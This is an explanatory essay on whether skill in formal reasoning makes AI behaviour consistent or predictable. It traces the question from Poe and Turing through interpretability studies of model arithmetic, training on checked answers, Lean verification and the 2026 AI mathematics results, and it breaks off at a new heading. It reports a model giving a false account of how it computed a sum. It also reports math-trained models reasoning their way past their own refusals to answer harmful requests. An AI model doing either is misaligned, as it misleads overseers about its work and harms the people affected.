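# Does strength in formal reasoning make an AI system's behaviour predictable?

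## Why people expect a thinking machine to be logical

Formal reasoning is the derivation of conclusions by explicit rules whose correct use someone else can check, as in a proof or a long calculation. Computers have always been good at calculating, and recent AI systems have become strong at proving as well. Many people infer that a machine that excels at logic and mathematics will think logically about everything, pursue its goals consistently and so behave predictably. This expectation is older than the electronic computer. The objections to it are also old, and most of them dispute the inference from skill to behaviour rather than the skill itself.

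People show this expectation when they play against machines for money. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a guessing game, once against other students and once against two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The target can never exceed 67, so there is no point in choosing a higher number. Once all three players see this, there is no point in going above 44 either, and repeating this step eventually leads to zero. Zero is therefore the natural choice for someone who expects the opponents to follow the reasoning to its end. The average choice was 29 against fellow students and 23 against the chatbots, mainly because more students chose zero against the chatbots. These students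 cited the chatbots' reasoning ability but also, to the experimenters' surprise, their readiness to cooperate (players who tie share the prize), so the lower numbers only partly reflect a belief that the chatbots are logical.

Both chatbots answered 50. Misjudging them did not hurt the students, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. Those two systems are long out of date, but somewhat later ones also departed from textbook play. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found human-like habits in language models that played Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which two players each choose to cooperate with or betray the other). The models changed strategy according to the last result, much as people do, but more rigidly. Even models built to reason at length before answering sometimes had trouble finding a good strategy when they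 needed to adapt.

### An automaton that sometimes lost

The Turk was a mechanical figure that appeared to play chess. Baron von Kempelen built it in the eighteenth century, and the showman Johann Maelzel later exhibited it in the United States. Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path* recounts that most people believed a human was controlling it and wondered how the trick worked. Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and published his explanation in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836.

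One of Poe's arguments was that the Turk did not win every game, whereas a "pure machine" would always win. He reasoned that once someone had discovered how to make a machine play chess, extending the same principle would let it win a game, and extending it further would let it win every game. The last step was no harder in principle than the one before, so an inventor who had come that far was unlikely to stop there. Poe also thought regularity so important in machines that he took the irregular timing of the Turk's moves as evidence that it was not a pure machine.

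Poe was right that a person was hiding inside the Turk, but he was wrong about much of the rest. Library of America (2018) attributes his claim that a chess machine would always win to overconfidence in logic-based technology. In a passage that History of Information reproduces at length, Poe compares the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. In algebra, he wrote, each step follows necessarily from the one before, so it is easy to imagine a mechanism that runs to the solution without deviating. But in chess no move follows necessarily from any other, and the uncertainty grows as the game goes on. This is a good observation, though it is hard to reconcile with his claim about winning. Poe never considered that a machine could follow fixed rules faultlessly and still play mediocre chess, as nearly every chess program did for decades.

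### Turing on mistakes and surprises

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) drew a distinction that Poe lacked, between errors of functioning and errors of conclusion. He was answering the objection that machines cannot think because they cannot make mistakes, which he said confuses the two. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine do something other than what its designers intended. A machine considered in the abstract has no such faults by definition, so in that sense it never errs. An error of conclusion is a false output, and it can arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to what the machine prints. A machine in perfect working order might print "0 = 1" all day. It might also draw general conclusions from the cases it has met, a method that must sometimes lead to false results.

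In 1950, Turing wrote that an interrogator might hope to identify the machine by its accuracy in arithmetic, but a machine programmed to win the imitation game would give wrong answers on purpose, so its exactness as a calculator would not show in its behaviour. Three years earlier, he had told the London Mathematical Society that if people expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

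Turing also took up the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone. He wrote that machines surprised him "with great frequency", partly because he worked out what to expect hastily and carelessly. He thought the claim rested on a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, the assumption that a mind which has a fact has all its consequences at the same moment. Someone who knows a machine's rules still has to work out what they lead to, which can take a great deal of work. As an illustration, he had set up a small program on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a new number.

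The Manchester example shows that a fully determined machine can be unpredictable in practice to people who see only its replies, but anyone with the program and enough patience could compute the next reply. Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

### Minsky's diagnosis

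In a short section of *The Society of Mind* (1986) called *Must Machines Be Logical?*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, tried to say exactly where the expectation goes wrong.

People who design a machine know a good deal about how it works, and if they design it on neat, logical principles, its parts do run neatly. They then mistakenly expect the whole machine to look neat and logical from outside. Minsky compares this to confusing an agent with an agency. In his vocabulary, an agent is a part simple enough to understand by itself, and an agency is a group of such parts, considered by what they accomplish together. Someone can explain every agent in logical terms and still have no simple logical explanation of what the agency does.

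In Minsky's paraphrase, Poe argued that a real machine would be "perfectly logical" and so could never err. Minsky calls this a fallacy because we can use logical language to describe illogical reasoning. For example, a roulette program with the rule "after five reds in a row, raise the estimate for black" would commit the gambler's fallacy every time it correctly applied the rule. Turing would have called these errors of conclusion rather than errors of functioning.

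Minsky also doubted that good thinking is mostly logic. People solve problems by generating ideas and then testing them, and logic helps mainly with the testing. They can use it to reject an invalid conclusion but not to choose which idea to try, much as they can use grammar to check a sentence but not to decide what to say. A logical system without a goal would endlessly produce pointless truths such as "P or not P". Turing had similarly argued in 1950 that the rules of a logical system permit many next steps at each stage, and that a brilliant reasoner chooses among them better than a poor one, even if neither ever makes an invalid inference.

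Minsky's argument shows that logical parts do not guarantee logical behaviour, though some machines built from them, such as pocket calculators, do behave logically. He offers no measurements, and his argument does not establish how any particular system behaves, which has to be learned by examining that system.

### Kasparov and the pawn

In 1989 an interviewer asked Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, whether a computer would ever hold the title. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous ("Never shall I be beaten by a machine!") and said that intelligence included intuition and imagination. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity, quote the exchange in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In February 1996 Kasparov played Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer,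 and in the first game it pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, Kasparov recalled thinking that a computer would never make such a move.

Kasparov based his expectation on a decent description of how the machine worked. Chess computers calculated each line of play as far as time allowed and then judged the resulting positions mainly by counting material. A machine of that sort should not give up a pawn for a vaguely better position. He later learned that Deep Blue, which could look at more than 100 million positions a second, had calculated all the way to winning the pawn back six moves on, so by its own count it had sacrificed nothing. Kasparov knew the rules but misjudged the behaviour because he had not followed them as far as the machine had, a mistake very close to the fallacy Turing described.

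Once Kasparov understood the move, he felt reassured, and he spent the remaining games denying the computer any concrete goal to calculate toward. It played aimlessly, and he won the match. He thought his biggest advantage may have been that he could work out the machine's priorities while it could not work out his. So knowing how the machine worked did help him predict its general tendencies, at least while it stayed the same. Friedel (2026) recalls in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* that he lost a second match 3½ to 2½ a year later.

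Yudkowsky and Soares call the underlying error "mechanomorphism", which means thinking about an AI as if it were a "mere machine" with the qualities people associate with machinery. They reject it as a way of making predictions, along with anthropomorphism (thinking about an AI as if it were human), even when the prediction supports their own side. *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, another supplement to the book, adds that thinking need not share the qualities of the computer it runs on, just as human thought does not share the qualities of neurotransmitters.

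The name is useful, but it covers two opposite expectations. In 1989 Kasparov expected too little of machines because he thought they could only calculate. Poe expected too much because he thought a machine that could play chess at all would never lose. Both men inferred how a machine would behave from the word "machine". Yudkowsky and Soares mostly discuss underestimates like Kasparov's. The belief that an AI that is good at mathematics must be consistent and predictable is closer to Poe's overestimate.

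### What speaks for the expectation

One reason people expect a thinking machine to be logical is that AI was closely tied to logic from the start. At the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where the field got its name, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented Logic Theorist, a program that proved elementary theorems in the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the thinking behind such work to logicians' account of a proof as a series of inferences, each of which leads by rule from one formula to the next. Many of these logicians went on to suppose that all thinking, not only mathematical thinking, could take this form, which would make a thinking machine a logical one.

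Everyday experience also encourages this expectation. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) describes the earliest programs as lists and loops of commands, written in languages that forced the programmer to imagine everything the program would do from one moment to the next. Such software is often predictable because somebody has already gone through its behaviour step by step. Turing thought that people form their idea of machines by generalising from the thousands they have seen, each with a narrow purpose and little variety of behaviour. This is a sensible way to learn about machines, but it fails when a new kind arrives. By Minsky's account, that happened as early as the late 1950s, with the General Problem Solver. Its programmers wrote rules such as "if the difference between what you have and what you want is of kind D, try method M", and the program applied them whenever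 they fitted. Although every rule was explicit, programs in this style solved problems in ways their programmers could not anticipate.

History aside, the expectation is partly sound, because a better reasoner is more predictable when a question has one right answer. Anyone who can do a sum can predict what a good calculator will show, and two excellent mathematicians who have never met will agree on whether a given proof is valid. How far this applies to an AI system depends on how much of its work has one right answer, and Poe's contrast between algebra and chess is a reason for caution. Logic alone does not settle how to answer an angry customer or which of two promising leads to follow first.

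### The terms, and three meanings of "coherence"

Today's systems are mostly language models, and nobody writes their rules of thought line by line. A *language model* is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its developers set the numbers inside it by training it on very large amounts of text. To write an answer, the program picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called *sampling*. A *run* is one execution of a model on a task, and because of sampling, the same prompt can give different results in different runs. Minsky's two levels differ more here than in the machines he was writing about, because the parts do arithmetic while the output is drawn at random from a range of possible texts.

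In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a program can often check the answers. Developers use reinforcement learning to make *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought*, before answering. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, is software of the older, rule-following kind that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Its approval applies only to the proof, not to the person or AI system that wrote it.

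"Predictable" can also mean two things. *Predicting the action* means saying which step a system will take next. *Predicting the outcome* means saying what result it will bring about, but not how. For example, an amateur playing a modern chess program usually cannot predict its next move but can be almost certain of losing.

"Coherence" can refer to three largely unrelated properties, so evidence about one is not evidence about the others. *Probabilistic coherence* means that a system's probability judgments are consistent with one another under the laws of probability. A system that puts the chance of rain at 70 per cent and the chance of no rain at 50 per cent lacks it. *Preference coherence* means that a system's choices are consistent with one another. For example, they never run in a circle, as they do for someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. *Error-incoherence*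 is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between runs rather than from a repeated mistake. A model that answers 41 on every run when the right answer is 42 is always wrong but has no error-incoherence.

### The expectation as five claims

People tend to accept the expectation as a whole, but it contains at least five claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reasonably reject the next.

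1. Exact computation gives exact thinking. The machine's arithmetic contains no slips, so its conclusions will contain none. Turing's errors of conclusion and Minsky's illogical rules are direct counterexamples to this as a general law.
2. Skill in mathematics gives logical reasoning elsewhere. A system that can prove hard theorems will reason just as soundly about a contract, a diagnosis or a quarrel.
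3. Logical reasoning gives consistent preferences. A system that reasons well will notice when its choices conflict and bring them into line, so that it ends up with preference coherence.
4. Ability gives pursuit of goals. A system that can achieve a goal will use its abilities to achieve it. The degree to which a system does this with a given goal is its *goal-directedness*.
5. All this gives predictability. An observer who knows that a system reasons well and holds steadily to its goals can say what it will do. Those who make this claim seldom specify whether they mean the action or the outcome.

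## How current AI systems do mathematics

The chip that runs a language model adds and multiplies reliably, but it does this arithmetic on the model's billions of internal numbers. When someone types "36+59=", the model does not pass 36 and 59 to the chip's adding circuit, unless its developers have given it a calculator to call on. Without one, its ability to add them depends on how training has set the internal numbers. Nobody wrote the procedure it uses, so researchers have to look inside the model to find it. They can therefore test the first of the five claims, that exact computation gives exact thinking, on a single sum.

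### One sum, traced

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, calculates 36+59. A model's neurons (the simple units that pass numbers to one another) are hard to interpret because each one does many unrelated jobs, so the researchers built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. They then mapped how these features affected one another and the answer. To test such maps, they suppressed or swapped features in the original model and checked whether the output changed as the map predicted.

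"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum. Features for "add something near 57" feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path computes only the last digit. The model seems to have memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, much as schoolchildren do. Neither path produces the answer by itself, but together they give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

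This procedure gets the tens digit from an estimate, whereas the school method gets it right by carrying a 1 from the units column. On this simplified picture, the estimate only has to be within five of the true sum. If it were further off, the result would be wrong by ten, even though the chip had done every multiplication correctly.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer exchange and found that the same features had produced it as before, so the reply was false. In their account, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them separately, through many small adjustments that left no description of the method. The model gave this explanation after its answer, whereas a reasoning model writes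 its chain of thought first and can use what it has written. One false report about a sum therefore does not show that a chain of thought has no effect on the answer.

The model applies the learned rule in different contexts, so it has not merely memorised a sentence. The same last-digit feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations of a journal called Polymer, where the model had to predict the year of volume 36. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

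Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The trace shows that one model contains such a procedure, which is enough to refute the general claim about exactness, but it does not show how every model adds.

### A bag of heuristics

An earlier study of other models, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), found something similar. It examined four openly available models, the largest of them Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, and concluded that they had neither learned a general method of arithmetic nor memorised the answers.

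The researchers used 226−68 as their running example. They located the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic by swapping in activity from a different sum and seeing which swaps changed the answer. In the smaller Llama model, these parts accounted for 96 per cent of its performance, and only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent, did most of the computation. One of these neurons became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to other patterns and slightly raised the scores of the numbers that fitted them. The model chose the correct answer, 158, because that number received the most of these small increases. The researchers could match 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a simple rule of this kind, and they called the whole set a "bag of heuristics".

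Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a more orderly process. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve like a spiral staircase. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which manipulates the helices of the two numbers to produce the helix of their sum. Researchers disagree about how orderly learned addition is, but in both accounts the model uses a different method from the one taught in school.

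A learned procedure can also be right nearly always but fail on particular kinds of input. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a very small model that Quirke and Barez trained to add five-digit numbers. The model failed on rare sums such as 77778+22222, in which a carried 1 has to pass through four digits in a row. Someone who tested it on a few hundred random sums could easily have concluded that it had mastered addition.

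All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and in these experiments they answered without writing out any steps. A reasoning model can write out the carry and read it back, which removes much of the difficulty. Each written step still comes from a learned procedure, however, so errors become rarer but remain possible.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Much of the strength of reasoning models comes from the reinforcement learning described in the previous section. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes how developers first train a model on many worked examples of reasoning, then use reinforcement learning to encourage long chains of thought.

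The second stage is a loop over problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem, say, sixteen times, and the attempts differ because of sampling. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise. In a common version, it then subtracts the group's average from each score. If four of the sixteen attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If all sixteen attempts succeed, or all fail, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the most useful problems are those it solves some of the time.

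At this stage, the model learns from which of its attempts succeed, so nobody has to show it how to solve the problems. If attempts that recheck the result succeed more often, the model will recheck more often. People don't have to mark the attempts by hand, which is a large part of why AI systems improved at mathematics so quickly.

But the loop rewards only a correct final answer. An attempt with two errors that cancel out earns the same +0.75 as a flawless one, while a valid argument with a copying error in the last line earns −0.25. Over many problems, valid steps earn more reward than invalid ones because they lead to correct answers more often, so the loop indirectly favours good reasoning. How strongly it does so depends on whether the model can reach the answer in an easier way. Højer mentions Steehly and colleagues (2025), who found that even nonsensical chains of thought improved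 performance on certain tasks.

The training loop also grades each problem separately, so it penalizes a contradiction between two answers only if at least one of them doesn't match its known answer. It doesn't reward consistency on matters without an answer key, which is one reason to treat transfer to other subjects as an open question.

Checking the final answer is of little use for proofs, because the conclusion is known from the start and only the argument is in doubt. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, required complete proofs for ten research-level problems. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company used experts' comments to reassess the attempts. It considered at least five likely to be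 correct and accepted that one it had been confident in was wrong.

### Guessing steps and checking them

Proof assistants such as Lean offer a way around the shortage of experts, because they can check the steps of a formal proof that a language model proposes.

Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It might start by writing the numbers as 2a and 2b. Lean accepts this and displays what is left to prove, which is that 2a + 2b is twice some whole number. If the model proposes a × b as that number, Lean rejects the step, because 2a + 2b does not in general equal 2(a × b). If it proposes a + b, Lean accepts the step and the proof is complete. Real proofs may need many thousands of such steps, and a model may write long stretches before submitting them, but the model still proposes the steps and Lean checks them.

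Only the checker is strictly logical. The search for a proof can use anything, including partly recalled arguments and guesses, because a bad guess wastes time but doesn't make the finished proof less sound. This is close to Minsky's distinction between testing ideas and choosing which to try. An accepted proof establishes its theorem, but if the search fails, the statement may be false or the model may have stopped too soon.

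Grading only a model's final answers can reward it when two errors in its reasoning cancel out. Developers can prevent this by rewarding the model only when the proof checker Lean accepts its proof, but that method still doesn't reward consistency outside the proof.

Until recently, a drawback of the method was the work needed to put ordinary mathematics into a form that Lean can read. AI systems now do much of this work, which mathematicians call *autoformalization*. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalized 26 textbooks, but the paper was full of errors. In early September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A large group of AI agents had produced the proof in 11 days, using about 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that it worked. By 9 November, Anthropic's researchers said they could do the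 same in 30 hours.

### What Lean's approval covers

Lean's core program, the kernel, checks a proof against a particular statement, using particular definitions. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) points out that the result can be sound in those terms and still not support the claim it is cited for. This can happen even if the kernel has no flaw and nobody tries to exploit one. A flaw in the kernel would be worse, because training that rewards acceptance would reinforce any false proof the kernel accepted.

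OpenAI's best-known result came on 8 September 2026, when the company announced that an unreleased model had settled a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. The model's answer was that they do not. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the solution took about 88 hours to develop and 17 more to formalize and verify. OpenAI published a long paper in ordinary mathematical English, along with Lean code that it described as a formalization of the paper's results.

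*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compared the written proof with the Lean code. In Lemma 8.6, a step towards the main theorem, the written proof claims a stronger estimate than the code proves. Lean accepted every line of the code, but this does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code contains a solution, though a different one from the written proof's, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

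So somebody still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what the accompanying text claims, though this is much less work than reading the proof. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites an analysis by Kallel and El Louadi of another release of AI-written results, in which the statements people had to audit were a small fraction of the checked material. Similarly, the organisers of the public Lean leaderboard use only software to determine whether a submitted solution counts, but new problems are carefully reviewed first.

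### The record in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had instead found existing papers with solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, had missed those papers. He explained that "open" on the site means only that he does not know of a solution.

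AI systems have become much better at mathematics since that episode. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. QbitAI, a technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. Epoch had by then replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores come from slightly different tests, but the rise is too large for the corrections to explain most of it.

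With little left to learn from such tests, OpenAI turned to unsolved problems. In May 2026 an unreleased model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points, and in August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on ten more problems. Each had been open for at least a decade, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, and all ten results came with proofs that Lean can check, for roughly $2,000 in computing costs. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances too.

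On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. They form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result with its consequences or alternative proofs, so the number of solved problems is well below 722. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that the model was given roughly 4,000 problems. If each family represents one problem, the success rate was about 9 per cent, which is very high for open research problems but means that the model usually failed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the failures too. Without them, outsiders cannot learn which kinds of problem the model can solve.

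The correctness of this work is only partly established. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to the notes OpenAI published with them, though Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. The rest depends on human readers, who soon found an error. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. One contained a sign error, a mistake people don't expect a machine to make, and the other two relied on its construction.

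OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company said its own audit had found the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The Infobae article, from the end of November, also reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean check will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

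Human checking is slow, partly because some of the manuscripts are very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification.

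OpenAI announced three further results on 26 October. One is a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction. Another refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time needed to solve certain problems by computer. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that the company had each proof in Lean the day after its models produced it, and that independent review is still to come. The third result, for now only a claim, concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it.

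### Whether this is reasoning

Some researchers hold that language models only reproduce the form of reasoning, however good the results. Højer argues this with simple mathematics. If a language model reasoned logically, rewording a text without changing its logical content should not change the probabilities of what comes next. And if a conclusion follows from the text by a valid rule, the model should give it a probability of 1. Højer allows for a small deviation from each standard, but argues that nothing in the training forces either deviation to zero. Models learn regularities in their data, so where the data are mostly logical, the output will mostly look logical too, but this is not guaranteed.

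Højer supports this by describing a language model as a Markov process, a system in which the chances for the next state depend only on the present one. The description is accurate, but it applies to almost any system, including a proof assistant running on an ordinary computer, where every probability is 0 or 1. Nobody doubts that a proof assistant follows logic, so the argument depends mainly on how language models are trained. Højer writes that a model still learns to produce the most likely next piece of text given a body of writing. This fits older models better than those trained on checked answers, because that training reinforces whatever reaches the right answer, including lines of argument that are rare in the original data.

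Evidence from inside a model also counts against a purely superficial account. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found one internal step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the output changed to Sacramento, which shows that the model had used the intermediate step. They also found a shortcut from the question to the answer operating alongside this two-step route.

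People disagree about what the models contributed to the new theorems. Scientific American examined one of Astra's results and found that the key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. The magazine credits the model with superhuman patience in piecing ideas together rather than any profound insight. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". In the Navier–Stokes case, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI gained access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

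Copying no longer plausibly explains the best results, because those proofs did not exist before. Højer's narrower point, that the models offer no guarantee of logical consistency, is still correct, and the withdrawn manuscripts support it. But if reasoning requires such a guarantee, then only the checker reasons, and mathematicians do not. When the startup Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that mathematicians had built up over tens of thousands of pages, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

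## Does skill in mathematics carry over to other reasoning?

Researchers have tested the second of the five claims, that skill in mathematics carries over to logical reasoning elsewhere, in two ways. Some train a model on mathematics alone and measure how its other abilities change. Others test whether an already trained model reasons logically when a problem does not look like a logic problem. The two methods can give different answers, since a model could become better at programming by training on mathematics and still reject a valid argument because the conclusion sounds silly.

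### Training on nothing but mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which were all strong at mathematics. They also gave the models other reasoning tasks (programming, graduate-level science, planning and medical questions) and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions or answering questions about a conversation. In most of the models, gains in mathematics did not carry over to other areas.

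The best predictor of success was the training method. Some models were trained with reinforcement learning and others with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions piece by piece, usually ones that a stronger model wrote. The models trained with reinforcement learning did much better outside mathematics.

Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They took Qwen3-14B-Base, a mid-sized model not yet trained as an assistant, and trained one copy by each method on the same mathematics problems. The fine-tuned copy learned from long solutions by a larger model, while the other received only the correct answers. The scores below are percentages.

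| Test | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

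Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught competition mathematics about equally well. But the fine-tuned model got worse at programming and lost more than a third of its score on following instructions, while the model trained with reinforcement learning improved on all twelve tests in the study. Huan and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning changes a model less. They compared each model's internal activity and word probabilities before and after training, and found that reinforcement learning had changed both less than fine-tuning had. The words whose probabilities it did change were mostly words used in argument, such as "But" and "So".

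Some of this apparent transfer may have little to do with reasoning. A base model is trained to continue text and often hasn't learned to answer questions in the expected form, which could explain its starting score of 10 per cent on questions about a conversation. The study's summary measure, the Transferability Index, divides a model's average relative gain in another area by its average relative gain in mathematics, so a low starting score can dominate the result. A third version of the model, fine-tuned on solutions without long thinking, scored +741.5 for other reasoning even though its programming got worse. Its planning score had risen from 10.7 to 69.3, and its mathematics had improved only a little.

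### Longer training and better examples

The poor results of supervised fine-tuning depend partly on when training stops. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model on 20,480 long solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the examples, they found, as Huan and colleagues had, that mathematics improved a lot, other reasoning improved little, and instruction following got worse.

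They then continued for eight passes. On several tests outside mathematics, the scores fell at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. Programming rose from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent, science from 44.1 to 63.3 and instruction following from 64.2 to 68.9. The model's answers tended to be longest when its scores were lowest. At that stage it kept exploring unproductive approaches, but later it reached more right answers with less text.

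The choice of training examples also mattered. When Ren and colleagues replaced the long solutions with short human-written ones of mixed quality, for the same problems, the programming score dropped to 20.4 per cent. They also trained the model on about 20,000 worked games of Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 3, 5 and 7 to make 26 (3 × 7 + 5). This raised the science score to 53.0 per cent and the programming score to 43.8, though the game involves neither. The model probably learned a habit of trying something, checking it and backing up. A model needs some ability to pick this up, however. The smallest one they trained, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test, and Ren and colleagues suggest that weaker models mainly imitate the length of the solutions.

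The training also had a surprising effect. Although the long solutions contained nothing harmful, the models became much more likely to comply with harmful requests. They often began with a warning, then justified complying in the chain of thought (as being "for educational purposes", say) and gave the dangerous details. Such self-justification appeared in 6.3 per cent of responses before training and 67.3 per cent after. When the exploratory thinking was cut from the same solutions, the figure after training was 31.0 per cent. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to persist past obstacles and treated its own refusal as one of them. This is only a hypothesis, but it means that transfer from mathematics need not make a model's behaviour easier to predict.

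Ren and colleagues also compared the two methods directly, using the same problems and the same number of training updates. This time supervised fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. However, they did not equalise the total computation, and they warn that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its setup, so it is still unclear which method is better. The evidence that some transfer happens is much stronger, at least in models of this size. It is harder to say how much of a frontier model's skill in other subjects comes from mathematics, because developers train such models on many subjects together.

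### Arguments with silly conclusions

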